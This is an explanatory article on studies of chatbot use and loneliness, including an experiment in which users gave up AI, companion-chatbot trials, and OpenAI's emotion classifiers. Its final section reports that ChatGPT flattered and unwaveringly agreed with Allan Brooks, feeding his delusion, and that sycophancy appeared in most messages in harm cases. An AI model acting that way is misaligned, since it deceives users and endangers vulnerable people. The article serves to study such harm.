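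Small shares can also represent a lot of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's estimates alongside its total of more than 800 million weekly users. A 0.15% share of 800 million is 1.2 million people. By February 2026 the total had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same share would then be about 1.35 million people a week.

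These numbers are uncertain because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one in every thousand unaffected users, false alarms alone would produce a share of about 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

The later figures support the view that only a small share of users are strongly attached to ChatGPT, but asking it about one's personal life does not look rare. Such requests can affect people's relationships even if they feel no attachment to the chatbot. According to Faisal, OpenAI's researchers warned in the internal document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

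### What happened when people gave up AI?

The 2025 trial did not compare AI use with non-use. Zhao and colleagues made part of that comparison by taking AI away from people who already used it.

Between May and July 2026, researchers studied 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, roughly three times the average in the 2025 trial. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses, including those on other devices. The researchers gave the control group a short break, instead of none, to reduce the influence of participants' expectations and keep dropout similar in the two groups.

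Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and imprecise. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01.

The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10). In daily questionnaires, they reported interacting with more people than the control group did, and the gap widened over time. The overall difference in time spent socializing was not significant (p = 0.08), but it also grew. The researchers found no significant effect on working time, mood or broader psychological well-being.

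Two weeks after the break, 442 participants answered another survey, and the 14-day group was still less lonely (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Its members also reported using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The lasting gap in loneliness could come from new habits, from the earlier burst of socializing, or from differences in who answered the last survey.

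### A route that emotional classifiers would miss

Few of these participants used ChatGPT for companionship. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues propose that AI replaces small requests for help that used to bring people into contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or talking an idea through with a colleague.

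EmoClassifiersV1 would not detect this, because a request for a recipe contains no emotional cue. If this explanation is right, chatbots could affect the social lives of people who never say anything emotional to them.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. When the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of responses explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which might follow from giving up any absorbing app, and 42.3% reported little or no change. In an exploratory analysis, more time socializing after one week partly accounted for lower loneliness at the end. But the researchers did not assign anyone to socialize, and people who already feel less lonely may socialize more.

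In a later study, people who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up (p = 0.97), but people who had held their accounts for longer did (p = 0.02). The first result is in some tension with the 2025 findings on heavy use, because the heaviest users should have gained the most if hours with a chatbot were the main cause of loneliness. It fits the suspicion that heavy use in the 2025 trial was partly a sign of other things going on in people's lives. However, daily time was self-reported, and errors in these estimates could have hidden a real pattern.

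### How far to trust the deactivation result

Participants knew how long their break was and rated their own loneliness, so those who went without AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. Giving the control group a one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because participants could tell that one day was not much to give up.

The 14-day group could also earn a larger bonus for compliance, $80 compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. This may be why 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the fortnight, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues found similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, but this adjustment works only if they measured whatever made people leave. The money could also have affected how people felt.

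The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. When a study is small for the effect it measures, estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance, so the true effect may be even smaller. However, about 19% of those who finished in the 14-day group did not fully comply, which would tend to make an effect harder to detect.

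Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone deeply attached to ChatGPT would probably refuse. The experiment therefore provides evidence about ordinary, fairly regular users, but little about the emotionally engaged minority in the platform study.

Zhao and colleagues also make a new criticism of trials like the one in 2025. They argue that experiments that introduce people to AI can measure effects only on new adopters, while the consequences may grow as people build AI into their routines. Their result on account age supports this. But their own experiment had existing users go without AI for only two weeks, so it cannot show how lonely these people would be if they had never started using it.

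### Companion chatbots

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano compared chatbot use with a control activity. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either texting Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games.

Their finding of no overall effect on loneliness or social health is useful evidence against a large effect in either direction from moderate use over three weeks. It does not contradict the deactivation result. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations, which is four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues reported. The participants started using Replika because the researchers asked them to, so they may differ from people who seek out a companion.

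People who began with a stronger desire to connect with others were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but lonelier people were not. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships. The impact measure counted both helpful and harmful changes, so a bigger impact does not necessarily mean harm.

Studies that observe how people choose to use AI tend to be less reassuring. In *Psychological Science* in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness, and the reverse. The research that PsyPost described found links in both directions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This agrees with the deactivation experiment, but four researchers worked on both studies, so neither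 independently confirms the other. Like the link with heavy use in the 2025 trial, the links in these observational studies may not be causal.

Some results are also favourable. In 2026, Julian De Freitas and colleagues published a paper titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a generative-AI chatbot than people on a waiting list. The trial measured clinical symptoms, not loneliness, but it is a reason to doubt that emotional conversations with a chatbot are harmful in themselves.

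### What became of the classifiers?

OpenAI published the classifier code as *emoclassifiers* (2025) under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. In October 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied some of the classifiers to the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula, in a conversation of more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*).

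*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that Adler used a sample of 200 messages. Landymore writes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

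The exercise suggests that the classifiers can detect a severe case, but it does not establish that they can distinguish it from ordinary chats. Adler would have needed the same percentages for users who were fine to show that. If ChatGPT agrees unwaveringly with most people who ask it to check an email, a score of 85% would be weak evidence of a problem.

Moore and colleagues checked their own classifiers more thoroughly. They had a language model apply 28 codes to 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm, then compared its labels with human labels on 560 messages. Agreement between the model and the humans was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement among themselves was 0.613 on a related scale. They found signs of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, in more than 80% of the chatbots'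 messages, close to Adler's figure. But these were also extreme cases, and the comparison with human labels doesn't measure the error rates of OpenAI's classifiers.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance, the subject of the study, to its standard safety tests for new models. It used definitions "building on our prior work" but did not name the study's classifiers in its announcement. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. That estimate measures replies against OpenAI's own guidelines, and the company gave no figures on whether users became less lonely or dependent. The clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even the standard for a good reply is open to dispute.
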